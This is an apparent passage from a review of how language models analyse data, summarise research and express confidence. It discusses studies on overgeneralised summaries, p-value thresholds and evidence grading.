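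| Task | GPT-5.4, open | Claude Sonnet 4.6, open | Gemini 3.1 Pro, open | GPT-5.4, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the data | 95% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Infer from a sample | 67% | 64% | 66% | 78% |
| Explore for patterns | 54% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| Estimate a causal effect | 53% | 46% | 44% | 41% |
| Explain the mechanism | 47% | 45% | 36% | 83% |
| Predict new cases | 34% | 36% | 54% | 58% |

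All three models described data almost perfectly but did much worse when they had to go beyond it. Answer options helped GPT-5.4 most on questions about mechanisms, where its score rose from 47% to 83%. Guessing accounts for some of the increase, but the model was evidently much better at recognising an explanation than at producing one. The options lowered its score on causal effects. The researchers made the wrong options by altering variables or steps in the correct calculation, so there was always a plausible wrong answer to choose.

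Shi and colleagues then looked for the first mistake in each wrong answer: misunderstanding the question, choosing the wrong variables, using the wrong method, misjudging how variables relate, or drawing a conclusion that the analysis did not support. Two Llama models often chose the wrong variables, with error rates frequently above 30%, but stronger models rarely did. GPT-5.4 mostly went wrong in choosing or applying a method, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often ran the intended analysis but misjudged how the variables related.

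In exploratory tasks, errors in judging relationships included mistaking noise for a pattern, much as the older models had with the Dutch grants. Unsupported conclusions were most common in inference from samples, where the error rate was 10% for unsupported conclusions and 23% for faulty methods. Models therefore sometimes draw an unsupported conclusion from a correct analysis, but more often the analysis itself is faulty.

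Recording only the first mistake in each answer can exaggerate the shift of errors to later stages. Suppose a weak model chooses the wrong variables in 30 of 100 problems and a strong one in 5, and both misjudge relationships in 40% of the problems that remain. The weak model then makes 28 relationship errors and the strong one 38, although they are equally bad at judging relationships. Shi and colleagues divide each count by the number of cases where that error could occur, which removes the distortion only if those cases exclude answers that had already failed.

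Training on SDABench questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's open-ended score from 5% to 53%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 56%. The small model probably did not become nearly as good at science as Sonnet, so the scores must partly reflect familiarity with the analyses that the benchmark expects. The questions also give more direction than many users do. One template asks whether there is a significant correlation between two named variables, so the model has to run the test but doesn't have to recognise that one is needed.

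## Conclusions broader than the study: how models summarise research

When a model summarises a published study, the researchers have already analysed the data and worded the conclusions. The model only has to avoid making those conclusions broader. This can be difficult, because a summary can get every number right and still claim more than the study did.

### Three ways to widen a claim

Suppose a trial gave a new drug to 200 women aged 40 to 60 with frequent migraines, and a placebo to another 200. Over 12 weeks, attacks fell by at least half for 100 of the women on the drug and 60 of those on the placebo. A summary could put this in several ways:

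| Wording | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| "Attacks fell by at least half for 50% of the women on the drug and 30% of those on a placebo." | This happened in the trial |
| "Attacks fall by at least half for 50% of women on the drug and 30% of those on a placebo." | The same will happen to other women |
| "The drug reduces migraine attacks." | It works for people with migraine in general |
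| "Doctors should prescribe the drug for migraine." | Its benefits outweigh its side effects and cost |

The second wording only changes the past tense to the present. The third is a generic, an unquantified present-tense claim about a whole category, and the fourth turns the finding into a recommendation. None of them contains a false number, and the generic is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many patients the drug helps.

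Any of the wider claims may be justified. The drug probably works for a woman of 39 too, and other trials may have tested it on men. But that support would come from outside this trial, and someone who reads only "The drug reduces migraine attacks" can't tell whether it exists.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted how often models widen claims in these ways. They collected 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models released between 2023 and 2025 wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and some of the models also wrote 600 summaries of full medical articles.

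Two coders labelled each text "generalised" if at least one claim about the results was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. Otherwise they labelled it "restricted". A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them and mostly agreed. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The original abstracts set the baseline, and 54% of them were already generalised. This average hides a large difference between fields. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised, which leaves 88 of the 100 from the other journals. Models had little room to broaden those, so the medical abstracts are the more informative test. The six newer models summarised only the medical ones:

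| Model | Generalised summaries, plain request | Of these, abstract was restricted | Generalised summaries, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 71 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three worst models, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They calculated these figures by subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalised from the number of generalised summaries. The highest figure, for Llama 3.3 when asked for accuracy, understates how often the model overgeneralised, because only 80 abstracts were restricted to begin with and it broadened 73 of them.

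The opposite error was rare in the newer models, which turned a generalised abstract into a restricted summary at most 7 times in 100. Claude 2, an older model, was more balanced, broadening 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowing 13.

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because 40 of its summaries were generalised, compared with 20 of the abstracts. The odds ratio was 2.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 5.5, so a large difference remains possible. ChatGPT-4.5 performed almost identically, with 41 generalised summaries, but Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the models that did differ significantly. Its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the stricter one of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

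The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the plain request, the four older models each produced between 19 and 51 generalised summaries of the medical abstracts, compared with 31 to 89 for the newer ones. The number rose for Llama (51 to 89) and Claude (19 to 31 to 40), but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had 50. The researchers tested most of the newer models through chat websites but used a programming interface for these older results, so age was not the only difference.

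### Models against expert summaries

People also exaggerate when they summarise research, so the abstracts alone do not show whether models are worse than human writers. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts describe new studies for other clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

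The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. The difference can be large. Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the medical abstracts was 39, but its 89 generalised summaries were only about four and a half times as many as the 20 generalised abstracts.

The comparison with experts also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and no Claude model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote four of the six sets of summaries, and its odds ratio was as low as 2.1 in one set, while DeepSeek's was 29. The odds ratio of 4.85 is therefore an average over very different models. The experts were specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have generalised much more than they did.

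### Asking for accuracy

Asking some models not to introduce any inaccuracies in their summaries multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.9 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The number of generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that asking models to avoid inaccuracy may cause it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this. Another possible explanation is summary length. A single generalised claim was enough for a whole summary to be labelled as generalised, so if the request led models to write longer summaries, they had more chances to include such a claim.

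Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made generalised conclusions less likely. Their odds were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Most people who use a chat website cannot change this setting.

### Is a broader summary a mistake?

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether a summary is faithful to a text is a different question from whether the evidence supports it. The coders never judged whether a study supported the broader claim. They ignored sample size, for example, so "the drug reduces migraine attacks" would count as an overgeneralisation whether the trial had 40 patients or 40,000. A summary that repeated an unjustified generic claim from the text would count as accurate.

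Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the text claims, and that the original authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked evidence for it. This is a good reason to call the broadening a summarising error, but it does not show how often readers ended up with a false belief, which is the danger the paper warns about.

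Two of their examples show how much the errors vary in seriousness. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the population but wrote "is associated", which seems unlikely to mislead anyone. Another abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That summary doesn't limit the result to those doses or to 26 weeks, and a doctor might act on it.

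One could also object to the first example that the present tense is ordinary style. Tense matters more to the results than the three-part coding suggests. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and most recommendations are in the present tense too. In the detailed results for the older models, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and every prompt. In practice, the main measure is whether a summary contains a present-tense claim about the results. "The drug was safe and effective" would count as restricted, even though it leaves out the patients, dose and duration.

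Peters and Chin-Yee reply that the past tense ties a result to the people studied, and that leading medical journals already prefer it. A later experiment gives them some support. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees one-sentence research conclusions written as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same sentences. Respondents rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points narrower than generics on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

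Tense therefore changes how some readers understand a result. But the effect was much stronger among psychologists than among laypeople, and Peters and colleagues note that an earlier study of laypeople found no difference between the two tenses. So a switch to the present tense may matter least to laypeople, who depend most on summaries.

### What readers prefer

Grawitch also argues that readers expect a summary to interpret a study, and that summarising involves some generalising. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree, since members of the public want to know what a result means for them, not just what happened to the participants.

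The experiment also asked which wording best reports a significant, medium-sized effect:

| Wording | Human participants | ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | – |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | – |
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% |

Few people chose the plain generic, and preferences hardly varied with expertise. Many people called the generic overconfident, while ChatGPT-5's responses favoured it as direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did.

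However, the wording most people preferred still contains a generic. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders labelled a summary as generalised because Llama 3.3 had written that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after joint replacement. By that standard, the preferred wording is also an overgeneralisation. Readers apparently want the general point, as Grawitch says, but with a reminder that it comes from one study.

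ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek also rated generics as broader than laypeople did (by 0.25 and 0.53 points, respectively) and as more credible (by 1.05 and 0.69 points). Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as narrower and less credible than laypeople did. If models treat generics as especially credible, that could explain why they write so many. But the published version of *Generics in science communication* notes that DeepSeek often justified its ratings with established knowledge or related findings. One test claim was that statins reduce the risk of major heart problems, and there is good reason for a model trained on reports of many statin trials to interpret it broadly.

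### Models of late 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of Peters and Chin-Yee's test with the same coding on newer models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably find the same errors. That trial used only one text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and Grawitch rightly calls it an anecdote.

The closest larger test measures how certain a claim sounds, not how broad it is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings in the style of a newspaper. GPT-5.4-mini then compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original. In a check on 240 pairs of texts, its judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did. The newest models from three companies changed the certainty this often:

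| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

All three still changed the strength of many claims, but not in the same direction. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, which fits the excessive hedging that Liao and colleagues found in later GPT models. Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened claims twice as often as GPT-5.4 did. The 2025 advice to prefer Claude for faithful summaries may therefore be out of date, though a claim can become more certain without becoming broader.

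The tendency to overreach was clearer in summaries of whole abstracts. When five smaller models summarised 500 abstracts, they raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims, 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not yet checked this version of their measure against human judgments.

Their results contradict both earlier findings about settings and prompts. Temperature 0 increased distortion, mostly by making claims more certain. Telling models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result refutes the other. But a user can't count on a low temperature to keep a summary faithful, or assume that asking for accuracy will make it less faithful.

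Other recent work confirms that the problem persists but does not show how common it is. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) evaluated 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main fault in all three, though an unsupported claim is not always a broader version of a supported one. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of broadening, from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. When asked to compare two ways of training models, the agent answered that reinforcement learning generalises to new situations while supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training data. An automated judge found that the evidence was mixed and depended on conditions that the answer left out.

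That answer closely follows the abstract of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The agent repeated the paper's broad claim, apparently without making it any broader, and left out the research that complicates it.

### What is lost when a model reads only the abstract

Models can often read only a paper's abstract, because many journals charge for the full text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined what models miss as a result. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B read full articles from eight journals and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles received all three ratings.

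In the humanities and social sciences journals, the ratings for the abstract, discussion and conclusion were similar. In the other six journals, including ones on healthcare, electronics and agronomy, the claim was weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusion, depending on the journal. A model given only the abstract would therefore often miss the most cautious account of the result.

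This is evidence about articles, not about what models do with them. Thelwall did not compare the answers of a model shown only abstracts with those of a model shown the full text. The ratings come from a single model, and all eight journals belong to one publisher. A claim that is stronger in the abstract than in the discussion is not necessarily exaggerated, since the discussion may be too cautious. The results do count against Grawitch's view that abstracts are the most conservative part of a paper, at least in the strength of their claims.

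### How far authors exceed their own evidence

Checking whether an abstract exaggerates requires comparing its claims with the results in the same paper. *RIGOURATE* makes this comparison for 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models picked out the relevant text, figures and tables, then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored it again after reading each peer review, which raised the scores by 0.028 on average. Two specialists also rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the models was fairly good (0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

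The researchers then trained a small model to predict the scores and tested it on one claim in four wordings, with the evidence unchanged. The claim concerned embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent sentences, and how they move towards a central point during training:

| Wording of the claim | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| The authors "formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the centre | 0.85 |
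| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| The authors "find" that the embeddings move towards the centre | 0.2 |
| Observations "suggest" that this is one of several processes | 0.1 |

The paper contained experiments but no proof, so the first wording deserves its high score. The scores reflect how well the wording fits the evidence, but they are less reliable than the decimals suggest. The best untrained models reached 0.49 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and the best trained one reached 0.58. The target scores also come from language models, which may all miss some claims that are too broad if they find generics as credible as ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek did.

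The experiments measure how well models can detect overstatement, not how common it is in science. They also show why the abstract is not enough, since a reader cannot tell from the words "we formally prove" that the paper has no proof.

### Inherited or added?

Peters and Chin-Yee's counts roughly separate the overreach that models add from the broad claims they take over from their sources. ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalised summaries of medical abstracts. It added the generalisation in 48 of them, about three quarters, because those abstracts were restricted. The other 17 abstracts were already generalised. Claude 2 summarised all 200 abstracts and produced 105 generalised summaries, but it added the generalisation in only 10. The other 95 came from abstracts that were already generalised, mostly because 88 of the 100 non-medical abstracts were generalised.

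How many generics a model carries over from its sources depends on the field as well as the model. In medicine, where authors word their abstracts cautiously, most of the broadening came from the newer models outside the Claude family. In other sciences, even a perfectly faithful model would pass on many generics, only some of them justified.

Models also pass on "spin", wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models could accurately detect spin in cancer research when asked to. But models were more influenced by spin than clinicians and medical researchers were when interpreting the results, and the spin carried over into the models' plain-language summaries.

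The papers that models summarise may contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 23% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed as common as before. This is consistent with models removing hedges from the papers they help to write, but does not establish that they do. Thelwall cites a study that found hedging in the journal *Science* was already declining between 1997 and 2021.

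Research on language models can also draw conclusions broader than its evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,565 abstracts of papers that evaluate AI and found that the odds of a claim about language models as a class rose by 23% a year, before any correction. A paper may test one old model and state in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A chatbot that repeats this claim summarises the abstract faithfully but may mislead a doctor about what current models can do.

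Summaries of summaries also risk sounding more certain than the original research. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences from radiology reports that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

Whether a model corrects an exaggeration already in the text depends largely on what the user asks for. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra only to polish paragraphs from research papers, it withdrew 0.2% of the papers' claims, so nearly every exaggeration would have remained. When they asked it to address a reviewer's likely concerns, it withdrew about 10%. The study's two human checkers agreed that 18 of these changes were outright retractions, and both judged 13 of the 18 warranted and one unnecessary.

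GPT-6-astra made these corrections after seeing only one paragraph, so it also doubted some true claims. One paper said that one kind of summary simplified its source more than another, and readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed this. The model could not see those scores, and it replaced the claim with a statement that authorship and length did not establish how much a summary simplified.

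## Stated confidence and the strength of the evidence

Words such as "may" and "probably" can express doubt about a model's recall or about the strength of the evidence. Chemists have measured the melting points of the common metals, so if a model hedges its answer about one of them, the doubt is about recall. If a new drug has been tested in only one trial, doubt about whether it works may be justified even when the model can recall every detail of the trial, because one trial may not settle the question.

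A model can be well calibrated about what it remembers but poorly calibrated about what the evidence supports. Suppose it names 100 treatments that it believes a medical guideline recommends, with 95% confidence in each. If the guideline does recommend 95 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated about the guideline's contents. But if only 60 of the 100 treatments work, 95% confidence that each one works would be 35 percentage points too high.

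Most calibration tests use questions with known answers, so they mainly measure how unsure models are of what they remember. Open research questions have no answer key, so researchers need a substitute. EDB-Bio used experiments that the models had not seen, and the models' probabilities were mostly too low. Other tests use p-values or experts' grades of the evidence.

### How little separates 0.049 from 0.051

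A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference and the test's other assumptions held. People often misread it as the probability that there is no difference. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) describes a survey in which psychologists and students judged six false statements about a p-value of 0.01. None of the 44 students rejected all six statements, and only six of the 30 academics who taught statistics did.

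By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, although the strength of the evidence does not change abruptly at that point. Scientific American's *The Significant Problem of P Values* recounts that the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested this figure as a convenient limit for deciding which results to pursue.

Suppose 52% of patients recover on drug A and 44% on drug B. With about 302 patients in each group, the p-value is 0.049, and with about 297 it is 0.051. The difference is 1.97 standard errors from zero in the larger trial and 1.95 in the smaller one. If all differences were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% in the larger trial and 97.45% in the smaller one.

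P-values also vary a lot when researchers repeat a study. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) describes a study with a p-value of 0.005 and a repeat with 0.19, which may look like a failed replication. Their effects are 2.81 and 1.31 standard errors from zero. If the two studies were equally large and measured the same true effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide 29% of the time.

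### Description, prediction and advice

In earlier surveys, McShane and Gal found that researchers tend to treat significant results as proof of an effect and other results as proof of no effect. Statisticians did so somewhat less than other researchers. McShane and colleagues call this habit dichotomania. In August and September 2024, they gave the same three questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

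The first question describes terminally ill cancer patients who wrote daily about either their own blessings or other people's misfortunes. Those who wrote about blessings lived 8.2 months on average and the others 7.5. The question is which group lived longer on average. The second uses the trial with recovery rates of 52% and 44%, and asks whether someone from the same population is more likely to recover with drug A. The third asks which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe. The first two questions allow the answer "cannot be determined", but the third offers only drug A, drug B or "no difference".

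The researchers changed only the p-value and asked each version 100 times. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. For six of the thirteen models, *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* reports these numbers of correct answers, first with a p-value of 0.049 and then with 0.051:

| Model | Which group lived longer | Who is likelier to recover | Which drug to prescribe |
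|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100, 94 | 100, 31 | 100, 99 |
| GPT-4 | 100, 100 | 100, 1 | 100, 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100, 100 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| o3-mini | 100, 94 | 100, 0 | 100, 18 |

The errors on the first question are the clearest, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently treated a question about these patients as one about patients in general. When each answer option began with a statement that it concerned only the people in the study, the model answered correctly every time.

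The right answer to the prediction question is less clear. McShane and colleagues count only drug A as correct, which follows if all differences were equally plausible beforehand. Someone who expects most new drugs to do nothing could reasonably answer "cannot be determined", even with a p-value of 0.01. Anyone choosing between these two answers also has to switch at some p-value, so multiple choice can make a gradual change in confidence look abrupt. Asking for a probability would have shown whether the models' confidence actually jumped. Still, most of the models switched at exactly the conventional threshold, which suggests they were applying the convention rather than weighing the evidence.

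That defence does not work for the advice question. If the drugs have similar costs and side effects, even weak evidence for drug A is a reason to prescribe it. The trial also does not support a claim of "no difference". GPT-4o did well on both sides of 0.05, but its correct answers fell from 92 at a p-value of 0.099 to 36 at 0.101, just past the other common threshold of 0.1.

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, did best. However, the correct answer was always the first option, so a model that tended to pick the first option would also have done well. A version of each question in which drug B had the better results would have ruled out this explanation.

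### Warnings that made models more cautious

Some versions included six principles from a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association, or only the principle that conclusions should not depend solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. These additions mostly did not help and sometimes made the answers worse. With a p-value of 0.051, adding all six principles cut correct predictions from 99 to 10 for GPT-4o Mini and from 100 to 0 for Claude 3 Haiku. Adding only the threshold principle led Gemini 1.5 Pro to reject drug A every time, even with a p-value of 0.01.

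Gemini 1.5 Pro no longer switched at the threshold, but only because it stopped responding to the evidence at all. The warning seems to have worked as a general call for caution. It did help o3-mini a little. The single principle raised its correct predictions from 0 to 37 when the p-value was 0.051, and from 0 to 3 when it was 0.101.

When the researchers asked models to explain their answers, the models emphasised statistical significance even if the question gave no p-value. McShane and colleagues think this habit may be deeply ingrained. But GPT-4o's remark that the study did not report whether the difference was significant is reasonable, because without a p-value or a sample size nobody can tell how far chance might explain the result.

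Researchers in the earlier surveys were also much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, and they too did better on advice than on prediction. However, the closest p-values on either side of the threshold in those surveys were 0.025 and 0.075, which differ more in the evidence they provide than 0.049 and 0.051 do. People and models therefore show a similar pattern, but the surveys do not establish that people switch as sharply.

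These models are all old, and three multiple-choice questions are a narrow basis for the study's suggestion that fixing the problem may require a radically different kind of AI. More recent work shows that models still misread p-values, though not always in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that seemed to treat high p-values as strong evidence. In another example, an agent compared tooth loss in humans and three groups of other primates. None of the differences was significant, and the one closest to significance pointed towards less tooth loss in humans. The agent still concluded that humans tend to have more tooth loss.

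*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, found that models differ much more in how reliably they apply statistical concepts than in which concepts they mention. The gap between defining a concept and applying it therefore seems to extend to statistics.

### How experts grade evidence

A p-value accounts for only one source of doubt, sampling error, and only if the test's assumptions hold. Medical experts use evidence grades to account for other sources too. The best-known system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade for a risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or patients who differ from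 those the question is about. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, uses letters instead. It gives an A or a B to services it recommends, a C to those it suggests offering selectively because the benefit is small, and a D to those it recommends against. An I means the evidence is insufficient. The letters reflect both the certainty of the evidence and the size of the benefit, so a D can rest on strong evidence that a service is useless.

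A grade also does not settle whether a claim is true. Some medical treatments seemed well supported until a later trial found that they did not work, and doctors abandoned them. The earlier confidence may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time.

### Reading a grade from inside a model

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models encode these grades internally and can state them. The study covered 22 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and 20,611 medical claims with one of four grades from high to very low. For each model, the study trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the model's internal activity as it processed the claim. It also asked each model directly to grade the evidence.

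On claims held back for testing, the classifiers had a median AUROC of 71.8%, where guessing would score 50%. The models' stated grades were right about 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. These grades barely correlated with the true grades (−0.03, or 0.08 when the prompt included examples), compared with 0.34 for the classifiers. The comparison excludes six models that gave no usable grades without examples.

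Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. Further tests in the same study show that the classifiers trained on the models' internal activity had mostly learned which wording went with which grade in a particular source. A classifier that used only the words and word fragments in each claim did better than these internal classifiers, with an AUROC of 78.9%, and adding the models' internal activity did not improve it. When the internal classifiers were trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, their AUROC fell to 52%.

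The accuracy figures also make the classifiers look better than they are. Their median accuracy was 47%, well above 25%. But 48.5% of the test claims had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have beaten the median classifier. The classifiers had learned from thousands of examples that "low" was common, whereas the models had seen at most eight examples, with equal numbers of each grade. AUROC and the correlations are fairer comparisons because knowing that "low" is common does not improve them.

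A more basic problem is that the models received only the claims, not the studies behind them. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trials. Each of these claims was graded by how its trial's automated risk-of-bias score compared with those of other trials in the database. A doctor who read only that a drug reduced pain could not tell whether the trial was well run. A model with information about many other trials of the drug might reasonably grade the claim "high" and still be wrong by this standard, because the grade described only the trial behind the claim.

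The study is therefore good evidence that these models' stated grades did not match these labels, but weak evidence that the models cannot judge research they are shown. Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) come closer to testing that ability in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They gave models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews, which are expert summaries of all the research on a question, and compared the models' conclusions with the experts'. The models were overconfident and, unlike the experts, all lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. Reasoning before answering did not necessarily help.

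### Does confidence follow the source?

Another way to test whether confidence depends on evidence is to keep the question fixed and change the supporting text. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using questions on science, general knowledge and arithmetic. The models answered each question and stated their confidence. GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

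| Text shown with the question | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| An accurate explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of that explanation | 94.8% | 82% |
| The explanation plus statements contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| An explanation of a different question | 86.1% | 70% |
| A false explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |

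Some of these changes make sense. Half an explanation raised confidence less than a whole one, and a lucky guess did not raise it at all. But an irrelevant text lowered confidence by 6 points, when it should have made no difference. Confidence also varied much less than accuracy, so GPT-4o was most overconfident when the text was false, irrelevant or missing.

A model's stated confidence need not fall after a false explanation, although Kim and colleagues expected it to. The model reports confidence in whatever answer it gives, and a false explanation may lead it to give a different one. With false explanations, GPT-3.5's average confidence on arithmetic problems rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It may have become less confident in its original answers and very confident in new, wrong ones.

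A second experiment paired stronger and weaker support for the right answer, such as a respected source and an anonymous online post, or a controlled experiment and a witness's account. Both models' stated confidence was higher with the stronger support, though their accuracy did not always improve. The increase in confidence was in the right direction, but the experiment doesn't establish how large it should have been. All the questions had settled answers, so memory alone could justify high confidence, even when the source was poor.

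### Turning numbers into words

A model that has the right numbers must still put them into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

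The researchers generated the lists from probability distributions with two settings, the most likely value and the number of observations the prediction was worth, which ranged from 50 to 950. The second setting is an evidence weight like the one in the coin experiments. A model scored 1 if its phrases followed the order of the numbers perfectly and it used the whole range of phrases.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases closely matched the ranges that experts assign to them. For uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no other model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose middle-of-the-range phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the weight of the evidence. Giving them the two settings directly did not help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the right words rather than summarising the list.

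The uncertainty score is too harsh, though, because a prediction's spread depends on its likelihood as well as its evidence weight. A prediction near 5% that is worth 50 observations has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 for one near 45% that is worth 150 observations. A model that judged certainty by the spread of the list would reasonably rate the prediction near 5% as more certain, but the score counts that as an error. When the researchers scored the answers by spread instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

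The score also penalises models for leaving phrases unused, but "completely uncertain" would have been a poor description of any of the lists, since even the widest had a standard deviation of only about 7 points. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some caution may be appropriate, particularly in medical settings. But caution cannot explain why a model describes predictions equivalent to 50 and 950 observations in the same way.

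### When a caveat carries information

A caveat helps a reader only if it appears more often when the evidence is weak. Suppose half of a model's answers rest on weak evidence, and the model adds "more research is needed" to 80% of those answers and 10% of the others. A reader who sees the caveat can be 89% sure that the evidence is weak. If the model instead adds it to 95% of the weakly supported answers and 90% of the others, the reader can be only 51% sure, hardly more than the 50% before seeing it.

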